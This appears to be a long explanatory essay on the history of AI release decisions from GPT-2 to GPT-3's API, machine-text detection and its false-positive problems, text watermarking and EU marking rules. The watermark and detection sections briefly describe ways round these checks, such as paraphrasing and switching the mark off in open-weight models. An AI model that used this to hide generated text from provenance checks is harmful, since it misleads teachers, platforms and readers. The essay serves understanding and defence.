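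Brundage's main argument for caution was that publication is irreversible. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, compared GPT-2 with the face-swapping software behind deepfakes. The software's developers had published it openly, and people soon used it to make pornography without the subjects' consent.

OpenAI had already accepted Lipton's point that others could copy GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first. When a reader reminded Lipton of this, he replied that OpenAI had tried to address the problem but had not done so convincingly. Brundage judged the decision mostly by whether it would help OpenAI handle similar cases in future. By that standard, the decision could succeed even if withholding GPT-2 prevented no harm.

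### How long withholding worked

Shevlane's doctoral dissertation *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based partly on 42 interviews with AI researchers, traced what other groups did with similar models.

| Month in 2019 | Group | Model | What the group released |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, designed to write fake news so that researchers could study it | Code and smaller models; the largest model went to researchers who asked, then to everyone in September |
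| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | An attempted copy of the 1.5B GPT-2 | Code and smaller models only |
| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, Brown University | A copy of the 1.5B GPT-2 | The full model |
| August | Nvidia | Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters | Code only |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion parameters | The full model |

Leahy was an undergraduate who had taught himself machine learning. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project. Google gave him free computing time, which he valued at about $43,000. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published was about 80 percent of what he needed. In June he announced that he would release his model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

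Clark and two of GPT-2's developers talked with Leahy for an hour about how people might misuse his model, but he still leaned toward releasing it. He then spoke with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris did not think the model would do much direct harm, but he argued that researchers would one day build something truly dangerous and would need to be able to delay its release without others mocking or overtaking them. Leahy agreed, and explained in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) that he would withhold his model to support a norm of accepting such delays.

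Leahy's model also turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. In his *Addendum* (2019), he reported a perplexity of 109 on a test called LAMBADA, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. A perplexity of 109 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 109 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Leahy suspected that his model wrote worse than even the smallest GPT-2, though he thought the faults were easy to fix. Because the model was so weak, some readers considered his decision purely symbolic.

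Leahy's attempt showed that having the code and enough computing power did not guarantee a working copy. It also showed that persuasion could stop a release, at least once. According to the encyclopedia article *Connor Leahy*, in July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, which first set out to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's next and much larger model.

The Brown students succeeded two months after Leahy's announcement. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how the two master's students, who had no experience in language modeling, adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, and got results similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They argue that OpenAI's delay gave little protection because so many people could do the same. They also agree with the Grover team that such models help researchers detect generated text.

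They put the cost of training at about $50,000, close to Howard's estimate, and Google again provided the computing time free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project had used about $500,000 worth of computing time, most of it wasted, because they trained ten versions and the first was the best. He believed that a patient person could train one for less than $10,000. He said Google donated the time because it wanted to show that its own chips could train large models. Google asked the students to release their model quietly.

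Shevlane estimates that withholding GPT-2 delayed malicious users by about four to seven months. The delay was longer than the month or two Lipton had estimated, partly because some groups that could have published a similar model chose not to. But the Brown students could reuse code that the Grover team had published, so withholding the weights gave less protection as others shared the tools for producing similar ones. Falling costs also limit how long a delay can last. By May 2024, anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 for $20, as Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

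### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", also known as coordinated disclosure. Gokaslan objected that delays in that field often last only about a month. EFF rejected the comparison altogether, arguing that no software company could fix believable fake news and that waiting would not reduce the risk. It thought society as a whole had to adapt, so it wanted OpenAI to inform the public and give academics the full model.

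Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, also doubted the comparison but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that publishing research that exploits a weakness helps defenders less when society cannot easily repair it. They listed factors for judging whether a publication will increase or reduce misuse. They left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and faster research, which someone deciding whether to publish must weigh separately.

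Publication helps attackers only if they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway. Some can discover it themselves, and others may get it from fellow attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count a third possibility, that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher counted it, nobody would hold anything back, so Shevlane and Dafoe ask what decision would be best if the whole field made it. Their argument answers Lipton directly, but it works better as a case for a common rule than as a prediction of what one laboratory can achieve alone.

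To use published research, attackers must also notice it, understand it and supply whatever else an attack requires. Research intended for defense may help them too, since a description of a detector can show them how to evade it.

It follows that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have produced it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". For any group of attackers, let u be the share who could use a published model and w the share who would have had one anyway. Anyone who can build the model can presumably use it, so the share who gain from publication is

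u − w

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of amateurs could use the published weights and none could train a model themselves. Publication would then help 10 percent of amateurs. If 80 percent of moderately skilled groups could use the weights and 10 percent could train their own model, publication would help 70 percent of them. If those figures were 100 and 95 percent for state-backed groups, it would help only 5 percent. The effect also depends on what a laboratory publishes. A new scientific idea may help even very capable groups, code helps less capable ones, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

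The same reasoning applies to defenders, who may already know about the threat or be able to build the model themselves. The benefit to them depends on how many more people will work on a defense, whether an effective one exists, and whether people can deploy it at a reasonable cost.

These last points usually favor publishing flaws in software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding such flaws themselves. Other weaknesses are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

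Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is often used to exploit social habits, which can be harder still to change. Criminals who used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which nobody would want to give up. Readers can become more suspicious of what they read, but they may then distrust true reports too.

### The factors applied to GPT-2

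In February 2019, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the weights of the 1.5B model. A state could have trained its own model, so publication would have given it little. A small spam business probably could not have, or would not have thought it worth $50,000 or more. The weights would have spared it that expense and most of the technical work, but it would still have needed accounts, a way around spam filters and something to gain from better writing. Rao thought better writing was rarely what attackers lacked.

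Large technology companies employed researchers who could build a similar model to test their defenses. University researchers generally could not, and they would have gained the most from publication. The announcement had already alerted the public, even though the weights had not been released.

No patch was available. A program that recognized generated text could help, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers can discard the outputs it catches and publish the rest. Websites would also have to pay to run the detector and deal with false positives, so even a good one would protect people only where someone had installed it.

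These factors favor a delay with access for selected researchers, which is roughly what OpenAI chose. But the case for delay is not overwhelming, because GPT-2 probably gave the attackers in the middle only modest help. Someone who expected university researchers to produce an excellent detector quickly could use the same factors to argue for immediate release. People using the framework still have to estimate these factors themselves, and Shevlane and Dafoe call their conclusion about AI tentative.

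### Publication norms and their effects

In March 2019, the Partnership on AI, an association that OpenAI had asked for help with publication norms, brought researchers and company managers together for a dinner. They disagreed about whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing research. Shevlane reports that one senior manager left wanting to consider adding such a check to their company's review. Salesforce consulted the Partnership before releasing CTRL, then published the full model with a non-binding request that people not use it to promote violence or hate. In 2021, the Partnership issued recommendations on responsible publication to researchers, their employers, conferences and journals.

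Conferences had more direct influence, because researchers' careers depend on having papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. The following year it replaced the statement with a checklist. Authors write such statements after finishing the research, when they want to publish it, so the exercise may make them think about misuse without changing what they release.

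Emily Dinan and colleagues addressed release more directly in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021). They gave chatbot developers a framework for deciding whether and how to release a model, and software for testing it for harmful language. They asked developers to consider a model's possible benefits and harms together, and the values that might conflict. Like the Partnership's recommendations, the framework was voluntary.

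The best evidence that behavior changed is what companies chose to release. In May 2019 Hugging Face, which strongly supported open research, said it would not publish a larger model than OpenAI had. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same out of respect for OpenAI's researchers, although it thought they had exaggerated the danger. In 2020 Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, citing concerns about safety and bias, and Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion parameters.

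Fear of misuse was not always the main reason for withholding research. One Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed. An OpenAI employee attributed Nvidia's decision to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane could not interview the researchers behind several of the other decisions, which commercial interests may also have influenced.

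Companies could also enforce restraint by reviewing employees' papers before publication and blocking their release, which universities could not do. Shevlane notes that the ICML conference accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organizations in 2020, and that 54 percent had only academic authors. Any one of those organizations with enough computing power could have ended a delay that all the others observed.

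## Detecting machine-written text, 2019 to 2026

A reliable detector of machine-written text could help websites remove spam and teachers check essays. Detectors have improved greatly since OpenAI published one with the full GPT-2, though they still work best on text that nobody has tried to disguise.

### The detectors of 2019

Solaiman and colleagues sorted detectors into three types.

- **Simple classifiers** learn from scratch to separate human text from machine text. OpenAI's version looked at which words and pairs of words a text contained. On an even mix of human and GPT-2 texts, where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest GPT-2 but only 74 percent for the largest.
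- **Detection from word probabilities** uses an existing language model, with no further training, to calculate how probable each word of a text is. Generators favor probable words, so a text full of them may have come from that model or a similar one.
- **Fine-tuned detectors** are language models that developers fine-tune on labeled examples of human and machine text. OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model designed to analyze text rather than write it, and recognized the largest GPT-2's output with about 95 percent accuracy.

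These figures depend heavily on sampling, which is how a model picks each token from the probabilities it has calculated. The model can draw from all possible tokens, or only from a fixed number of the most likely ones, such as 40. In nucleus sampling, it draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90 percent.

A simple classifier's accuracy at detecting text from the largest GPT-2 rose from 74 to 93 percent when OpenAI limited the model to the 40 most likely tokens at each step, probably because the text then contained too few unusual words. A detector based on word probabilities was less accurate on the limited model's text, at 83 to 85 percent. Its accuracy fell to 76 percent after OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews but kept using the original model as the detector.

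A RoBERTa detector could also fail on text generated with an unfamiliar sampling method. OpenAI trained one on text in which each token was drawn from the 40 most likely. It was about 99 percent accurate on similar text but no better than guessing on text drawn from all tokens. Training on nucleus samples from the largest model solved most of this problem, giving 94 to 97 percent accuracy across all four model sizes and three sampling methods. However, people who misuse a model may choose settings that the detector's developers never tried.

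Short texts were harder to classify. The RoBERTa detector exceeded 90 percent accuracy only when a text reached about 70 English words, which is longer than many social media posts.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) reported that the fake-news generator Grover recognized its own articles with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best other detectors. Each detector had learned from 5,000 generated articles and unlimited real news. Grover's developers concluded that the best generators are also the best detectors, and argued for releasing them so that defenders could use them.

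Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also enables misuse and that no such defense is impenetrable. Their results also weakened the technical argument for release, since RoBERTa was consistently better at detecting GPT-2 text than a GPT-2 model of equal capacity. Defenders might therefore need only samples of a generator's output, not its weights. The developer would still have to publish samples or give researchers access to the model.

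### How well people recognized machine text

Readers in the Cornell study rated the credibility of stories, but other researchers asked people whether a machine had written a text. Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues built GLTR, a program that colors each word according to how predictable a language model finds it. Human writers use more surprising words, so a passage with few of them is more likely to be machine-written. GLTR raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54 to 72 percent. They still found it easier to identify a text as probably machine-written than to be confident that a human wrote it.

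In another 2019 study, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues found that paid online workers did little better than chance at identifying machine-written text, while university students who had first discussed several examples did much better. People had the most trouble with text sampled from a short list of likely tokens, which was the easiest for programs to detect. Such text contains few unusual words to alert a reader, but a program can detect that they are missing.

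GPT-3 made machine-written text harder to detect. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) asked people to distinguish real news articles of about 200 words from articles written by GPT-3. Participants were right about 52 percent of the time when judging the largest model's articles, compared with 86 percent for those from a deliberately poor model. Unaided readers were no longer a reliable safeguard, at least for short news articles.

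### Why false positives matter so much

A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both human and machine text can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags if machine text is rare. If a website receives 10,000 texts and 1 percent of them are machine-written, the detector would flag about 95 machine-written texts and 495 human ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
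| Synthetic texts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Human texts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

If a detector that is 95 percent accurate on both human and synthetic text checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 are synthetic, it flags 590, and only 95 of those, or about 16 percent, are synthetic. With 99.9 percent accuracy, the level OpenAI had suggested a practical detector would need, the share would be about 91 percent. If half of all texts were synthetic, 95 percent of the texts flagged by the less accurate detector would be synthetic. To estimate how likely it is that a flagged student used a model, a teacher therefore needs to know how common such use is as well as how accurate the detector is.

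A detector that misses nearly all machine-written text can still be useful on large groups of texts if it has very few false positives. The Middlebury researchers relied on this when they argued that a few flagged posts could justify an investigation. Suppose a detector catches 2 percent of machine-written posts and wrongly flags one human post in 10,000. In 1,000 posts from a network of accounts, it should flag about 20 if a model wrote them all, but most likely none if people did. Even five flags would be very unlikely if people had written all the posts.

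This calculation assumes that errors on different posts are independent. If one person's writing style triggers false positives, or if the accounts repeat the same text, the errors will cluster. The investigator must also know which accounts belong together before counting the flags. The result would be evidence about the network as a whole, and would not prove that a model wrote any particular post.

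### OpenAI's 2023 detector and non-native writers

In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI published a free classifier meant to recognize text from many models. In the company's own tests, it labeled 26 percent of machine-written texts "likely AI-written" and gave 9 percent of human texts the same label. At those rates, if 1 percent of texts were machine-written, only about 3 percent of its flags would be correct. OpenAI warned users not to rely on it as their main evidence, and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

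False positives can also fall mainly on one group. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled about 61 percent of these essays as machine-written, but almost none of the essays by American eighth graders.

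The likely cause was vocabulary. People writing in a second language often choose common words, which are predictable to a language model, and most of the detectors treated predictability as a sign of machine writing. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, far fewer were flagged, even though a machine had now helped to write them. The samples were small and the detectors are now old, so the 61 percent figure does not describe current products. But the study shows why a school with many international students needs to know the false-positive rate for those students, not just the average.

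### Is detection impossible in principle?

Solaiman and colleagues expected that detectors based on content would eventually fail if generated text came to match the full range of human writing. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave this idea a mathematical form in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*

They measured the gap between human and machine text by total variation distance, TV. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. It equals 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. They measured a detector's performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random machine text a more suspicious score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For any detector,

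AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.5, no detector can achieve an area under the ROC curve above 0.875. If the distance is 0.1, the limit is 0.595, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Better engineering cannot overcome these limits because they result from the overlap between the texts that people and the model produce.

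Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit for one text does not apply to a collection. If human and machine writing differ at all, small pieces of evidence accumulate as a detector sees more text from the same source. For example, suppose TV is only 0.1 and a detector knows which set of texts the machine produces 10 percentage points more often. It can count how many texts in a collection belong to that set and compare the count with a threshold halfway between the two expected values. For n independent texts, the probability of either kind of error is at most

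exp(−n × TV² / 2)

With 1,000 texts, this is less than 1 percent, which helps someone investigating a large network of accounts but not a teacher checking one essay.

The limit also doesn't show how close current models are to human writing. Developers train assistants to give helpful, polished answers, which can make their style more recognizable. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) cites AI models' tendency to use the word "quietly". The tests of 2025 and 2026 show that detectors can find such differences in ordinary output.

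### Tests of commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

Developers of commercial detectors advertise almost perfect accuracy. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram claimed 99.98 percent accuracy on AI-generated text, and GPTZero claimed 99.76 percent on average, with false positives on 0.08 percent of human texts. Both accuracy figures come from the companies' own tests.

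In independent tests, the best products have become very good at telling fully human text from fully machine-written text. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that Pangram almost never mistook one for the other across a varied set of passages, and that commercial detectors did much better than an older RoBERTa-based one. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and also ranked Pangram first, with an overall score of 0.982. GPTZero scored 0.909, and Originality.ai and the open-source program ImBD tied for third at 0.897. Originality.ai caught more machine text than some rivals but also wrongly flagged more human text as machine-written.

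Old documents are a good test of false positives because no one could have written them with a modern assistant. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the detectors GPTZero and Pangram on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI", but they also have a "mixed" label for text that combines human and machine writing. GPTZero's false positives rose roughly tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted less confident results. Pangram's also rose sharply when "mixed" labels counted. The researchers could not measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because they did not know which recent applicants had used AI.

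Many people now write part of a text themselves and have a model edit the rest. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) finds that detection results depend on what counts as AI text, and that even Pangram, a detector trained to avoid false positives, can have a high false positive rate under some definitions. A university that permits grammar correction but forbids generated paragraphs needs a different test from one that forbids any use of AI.

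Combining detectors can reduce false accusations. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran an open version of Pangram and another detector, Binoculars, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. About 0.3 percent of the pages (5,278) were flagged by both, very close to the paper's estimate of 5,422 if the detectors' errors were independent. These figures imply that at least one of the detectors, used alone, wrongly flagged more than 5 percent of the pages.

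A website could flag a text only when both programs judged it AI-written. If 1 percent of the texts it received were AI-written and this rule caught 90 percent of them, about three-quarters of its flags would be correct. The 90 percent is an illustrative assumption, but the two programs tended to recognize the same AI-written texts, so requiring agreement should miss fewer of them than it would if their successes were unrelated.

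Agreement among detectors is weaker evidence of machine writing when the writer belongs to an unusual group. In Liang's study, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, or 20 percent. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged no more than about 3 percent.

### Watermarking

Instead of looking for accidental differences between human and machine text, a developer can add a deliberate one. A text watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers cannot see but a program with a secret key can detect. Anthropic traces the current methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They generally work like this:

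1. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token as usual.
2. A program combines the secret key with the last few tokens to produce a seed, the starting number for a random-number generator.
3. The generator gives each possible token a score. The scores look random, but the same key and preceding tokens always produce the same ones.
4. The program picks a token by a method that favors high scores among the tokens the model already considers plausible.
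5. To check a text later, someone with the key calculates the scores again and tests whether the text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would explain.

*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan, 2026), an article in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, gives a simplified example in which a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70 percent and the other half lower it to 30 percent. Averaged over all keys, both words remain equally likely, but any one key consistently favors certain words.

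Imagine that a text contains n such choices and that the key's favored word appears h times. In human text, h should be about n/2. The standard measure of how far a text departs from this is

z = (h − n/2) / (√n / 2)

With 25 word choices, a watermarked text should contain about 17.5 favored words, giving a z of 2. Human text would reach that by chance about 2 percent of the time. With 100 choices, z should be about 4, which human text would reach about 3 times in 100,000. Watermarks therefore work much better on long texts. They work poorly on mathematics, computer code and plain facts, because the model often has only one good option for the next word.

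Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is the best-known system of this kind. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The program draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, using scores from the key to decide each match. Google tested it on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Anthropic uses a version of this method for its Claude models.

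OpenAI announced its own system, textGrain, in October 2026. It limits how much the watermark reduces the randomness of the model's choices, so the model can still vary its answers to the same question. With a false-positive rate set at 1 percent, the detector recognized about 95 percent of 400-token passages and 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology, according to Fan. In an editing test, replacing 10 percent of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms reduced detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing 25 percent reduced it to 17 percent.

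In *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, the French company Mistral reported a detection rate of 91 to 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Mistral and OpenAI tested different texts, so their detection rates are not directly comparable. If 1 percent of texts carried the watermark, Mistral's lower false-positive rate would make about 90 percent of its flags correct, compared with about half at OpenAI's setting. Anthropic had published no error rates for its watermark when The Next Web (2026) examined it in August.

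The main weakness of these detection methods is rewriting. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that a paraphrasing program could defeat both the watermarks of 2023 and ordinary detectors. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues replied in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) that paraphrasing often leaves fragments of the original, which a detector can find if the text is long enough. When people had rewritten the text, detecting the watermark took about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, so the method would help with a long report but not a short post.

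A person who wants to avoid detection can also use an open-weight model. The program that selects tokens adds the watermark, so whoever runs the model privately can usually switch it off. An honest user may produce watermarked text without having a model write anything new. A press officer who has Claude translate a human-written statement will receive watermarked text, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own words for the mark to be detectable.

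### Legal duties to mark AI content

Several large developers introduced text watermarks in 2026 because of the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. It applies to providers that offer their systems in the EU, wherever they are based.

| Date | What applies |
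|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Providers must mark the output of systems that enter the market from this date. Organizations must label deepfakes and some published AI text. |
| December 2, 2026 | The marking duty extends to systems that were already on the market. |
| February 2, 2027 | Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must make their watermark detection work with other systems. |

Providers that fail to mark their output can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

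The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how companies can comply. It is voluntary, but companies that choose another method have to show that it works equally well. The code normally calls for two kinds of marking, a watermark and signed information attached to the file. Plain text cannot carry attached information, so a watermark is enough, and texts under 200 tokens don't need a watermark either. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters discussed this threshold with major providers. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting, rejected critics' claims that watermarks make AI writing worse in general and said that quality suffers only in very short texts.

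Companies have to provide a way to check for their marks, usually for free, but the code allows them to restrict access to verified experts for text because the results are less reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic both do so. Anthropic's detector is open to approved regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and certain other organizations, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Restricting access also makes it harder for someone to edit a text repeatedly until the detector stops finding the mark, but it leaves most readers unable to check a text.

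Anthropic watermarks text from supported models worldwide. Sharma (2026) reports in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that OpenAI is introducing watermarks for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, while business customers elsewhere can choose whether to use them.

The AI Act separately requires organizations to disclose that AI generated or altered a text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. China has required labels on AI-generated text since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text.

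### Was account data more important than content?

In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues predicted that metadata would remain central to fighting abuse, no matter how well detectors worked. Metadata is information about a text other than its content, such as how quickly someone wrote it, how many accounts share an internet address, and which accounts interact with one another. Large platforms already used metadata against spam written by people. If 200 new accounts post from one address within a minute, a platform can act without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the posts.

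This prediction holds up well for organized abuse. A spammer can paraphrase a text or generate it with an unwatermarked model, but still needs accounts and a way to distribute the posts. Investigators can also use account data to choose which posts to test together, which makes even a weak text detector much more useful. The evidence is indirect, though, because platforms disclose too little about their methods for outsiders to compare the two approaches.

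Solaiman and colleagues suggested that education systems might also need to track metadata, such as how long a student took to write something. But a teacher often receives only the finished essay, and commercial detectors have become much better at judging unedited text than the 2019 results suggested. Metadata can also mislead, since students in a dormitory may share an internet address, and someone who pastes in an essay written offline will seem to have written it in a second.

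## Hosted access and usage rules, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 but did not publish the weights. On June 11 it began offering access through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' programs send text to OpenAI's servers and receive GPT-3's continuation.

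OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice. Selling access would help pay for its research. The model was also so expensive to run that few besides larger companies could have used the weights, whereas a small business could use a hosted service. The third reason, as with GPT-2, was concern about misuse, since OpenAI could still restrict a hosted service after discovering a harmful use. Because all three reasons favored the same decision, it is hard to tell how much the fear of misuse contributed.

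### What the GPT-3 paper added to the 2019 assessment

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues reused Solaiman and colleagues' scheme for sorting threat actors by skill and resources. They again monitored forums where people discussed disinformation, malware and fraud. Since the burst of discussion that followed GPT-2's announcement, they had found fewer experiments with misuse and no successful cases. OpenAI also asked professional threat analysts about state-backed groups. The analysts had seen no change in the operations that might benefit from a language model, and they thought such models might not justify a large investment because nobody had convincingly shown that they were much better than existing ways of producing text.

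Brown and colleagues added an argument about incentives. They reasoned that malicious groups favor methods that cost little and are easy to use, which is why phishing is so popular. GPT-3 could make writing cheaper, but its output varied unpredictably. In their example, a bot that posts disinformation on social media writes coherently 99 percent of the time. Someone would still have to read the posts to find the incoherent 1 percent, which would limit how far the operation could grow without more staff.

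The saving could still be large. Let w be the time a person needs to write a post, c the time needed to check one, and e the share of posts that someone has to rewrite. With the model, each post takes an average of

c + e × w

If a person takes 120 seconds to write a post and 10 seconds to check one written by a model, and 1 percent of the model's posts need rewriting by hand, each post takes an average of 11.2 seconds. One worker can then produce almost 11 times as many posts. With these invented times, most of the remaining work is checking. Some propagandists might not bother to check. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that a few incoherent posts may not matter to someone who only wants to cause chaos.

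Brown and colleagues expected that researchers would eventually make models consistent and controllable enough to interest malicious groups. They covered the benefits in one sentence, listing uses such as completing code, correcting grammar and answering questions. They said they focused on harms to encourage research on them, not to imply that the harms were greater than the benefits. As in 2019, OpenAI had assessed misuse without measuring the benefits to weigh against it.

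### How a request passed through the controls

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, uses the example of a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions, which OpenAI's documentation suggested it would probably accept. A company that built one in 2020 or 2021 would have met these controls:

1. **Access.** The company applied for an account. OpenAI at first admitted customers from a waiting list, then let developers in supported countries sign up immediately from November 2021.
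2. **Approval.** OpenAI reviewed the chatbot before the company could offer it to the public. It asked whether it supported this kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the company planned to deal with misuse.
3. **The request.** A student typed a question, and the company's program placed it in a template after several sample questions and answers. One sample declined a question about politics, which encouraged GPT-3 to decline other unrelated questions. The program then sent the whole text to OpenAI.
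4. **Limits.** OpenAI restricted how often a customer could send requests and how many tokens it could use. It also set a maximum length for each answer.
5. **Filtering.** The company's program sent GPT-3's answer to a classifier that OpenAI provided, and withheld the answer if the classifier labeled it unsafe.
6. **Monitoring and removal.** OpenAI monitored how customers used the model. If the company quietly turned its chatbot into a general writing tool, OpenAI could notice the changed requests and close the account.

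OpenAI was most cautious about applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. It considered them safer if a person reviewed the output or the application was limited to one topic. Its rules changed quickly, and in November 2022 OpenAI launched its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

The filter depended on customers to install it correctly. In *Applying the content filter*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a company's founder worried that the instructions would limit the company's product to one-word answers. The limit applied only to the filter, which returned its label as a single token. Giada asked for details in *How does the content filter work?*, and a reply for OpenAI explained that the filter sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe and was meant to err on the side of caution. This caution reduces missed abuse but produces more false positives. In *Other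 languages and unsafe completions*, Cosmin asked how the filter would treat a word that means "how" in the writer's own language but is obscene in English.

Some usage rules illustrated the misuse-use trade-off by prohibiting legitimate uses along with harmful ones. OpenAI (2021) listed nine categories of prohibited content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. It banned adult content because its system could not reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones, although it made an exception for sex education. The political category covered campaigning, so even an honest candidate could not use GPT-3 to draft a leaflet. OpenAI said it intended to allow more uses as its filters improved.

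OpenAI also could see little about the individual people using each application. Closing a company's account would stop an abusive user but also cut off every honest one. OpenAI's current API lets companies attach an identifier to each user's requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, it can then delay responses to a suspicious user while it runs further checks, or block only that user.

### The case for structured access

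Shevlane generalized from GPT-3 to a policy he called structured access, in which a developer lets people use a model in certain ways without giving them the model file. He argued that debates about publication had treated a model only as information to be shared or withheld, when it is also a tool.

Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits by altering the model or building their own copy. Hosting helps with both, since users never hold the weights. Someone can still copy a hosted model by training a new one on its answers, but limiting requests makes this harder.

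Shevlane thinks withholding part of the information works badly because no partial release enables only good uses. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might produce offensive output, so they published the model without the code needed to generate text. People who found substitute code online had the full chatbot, while everyone else had nothing usable. GPT-2's staged release had a similar defect because the smaller models were worse at nearly everything, including the beneficial uses.

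One objection to API access is that outsiders can study less, and the developer can change the model or end their access. Shevlane suggested that researchers could send the developer a program that analyzes the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Approved researchers might get deeper access. OpenAI's early program was much more modest. In September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants, was admitting a "very limited number" of researchers, and gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so researchers who wanted to study misuse could hardly count on getting in.

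The other objection is that hosting gives a few companies power over everyone else. OpenAI wrote the rules for GPT-3, judged whether applications met them, and earned money from the ones it approved. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's products, while other companies had to apply for access to the API.

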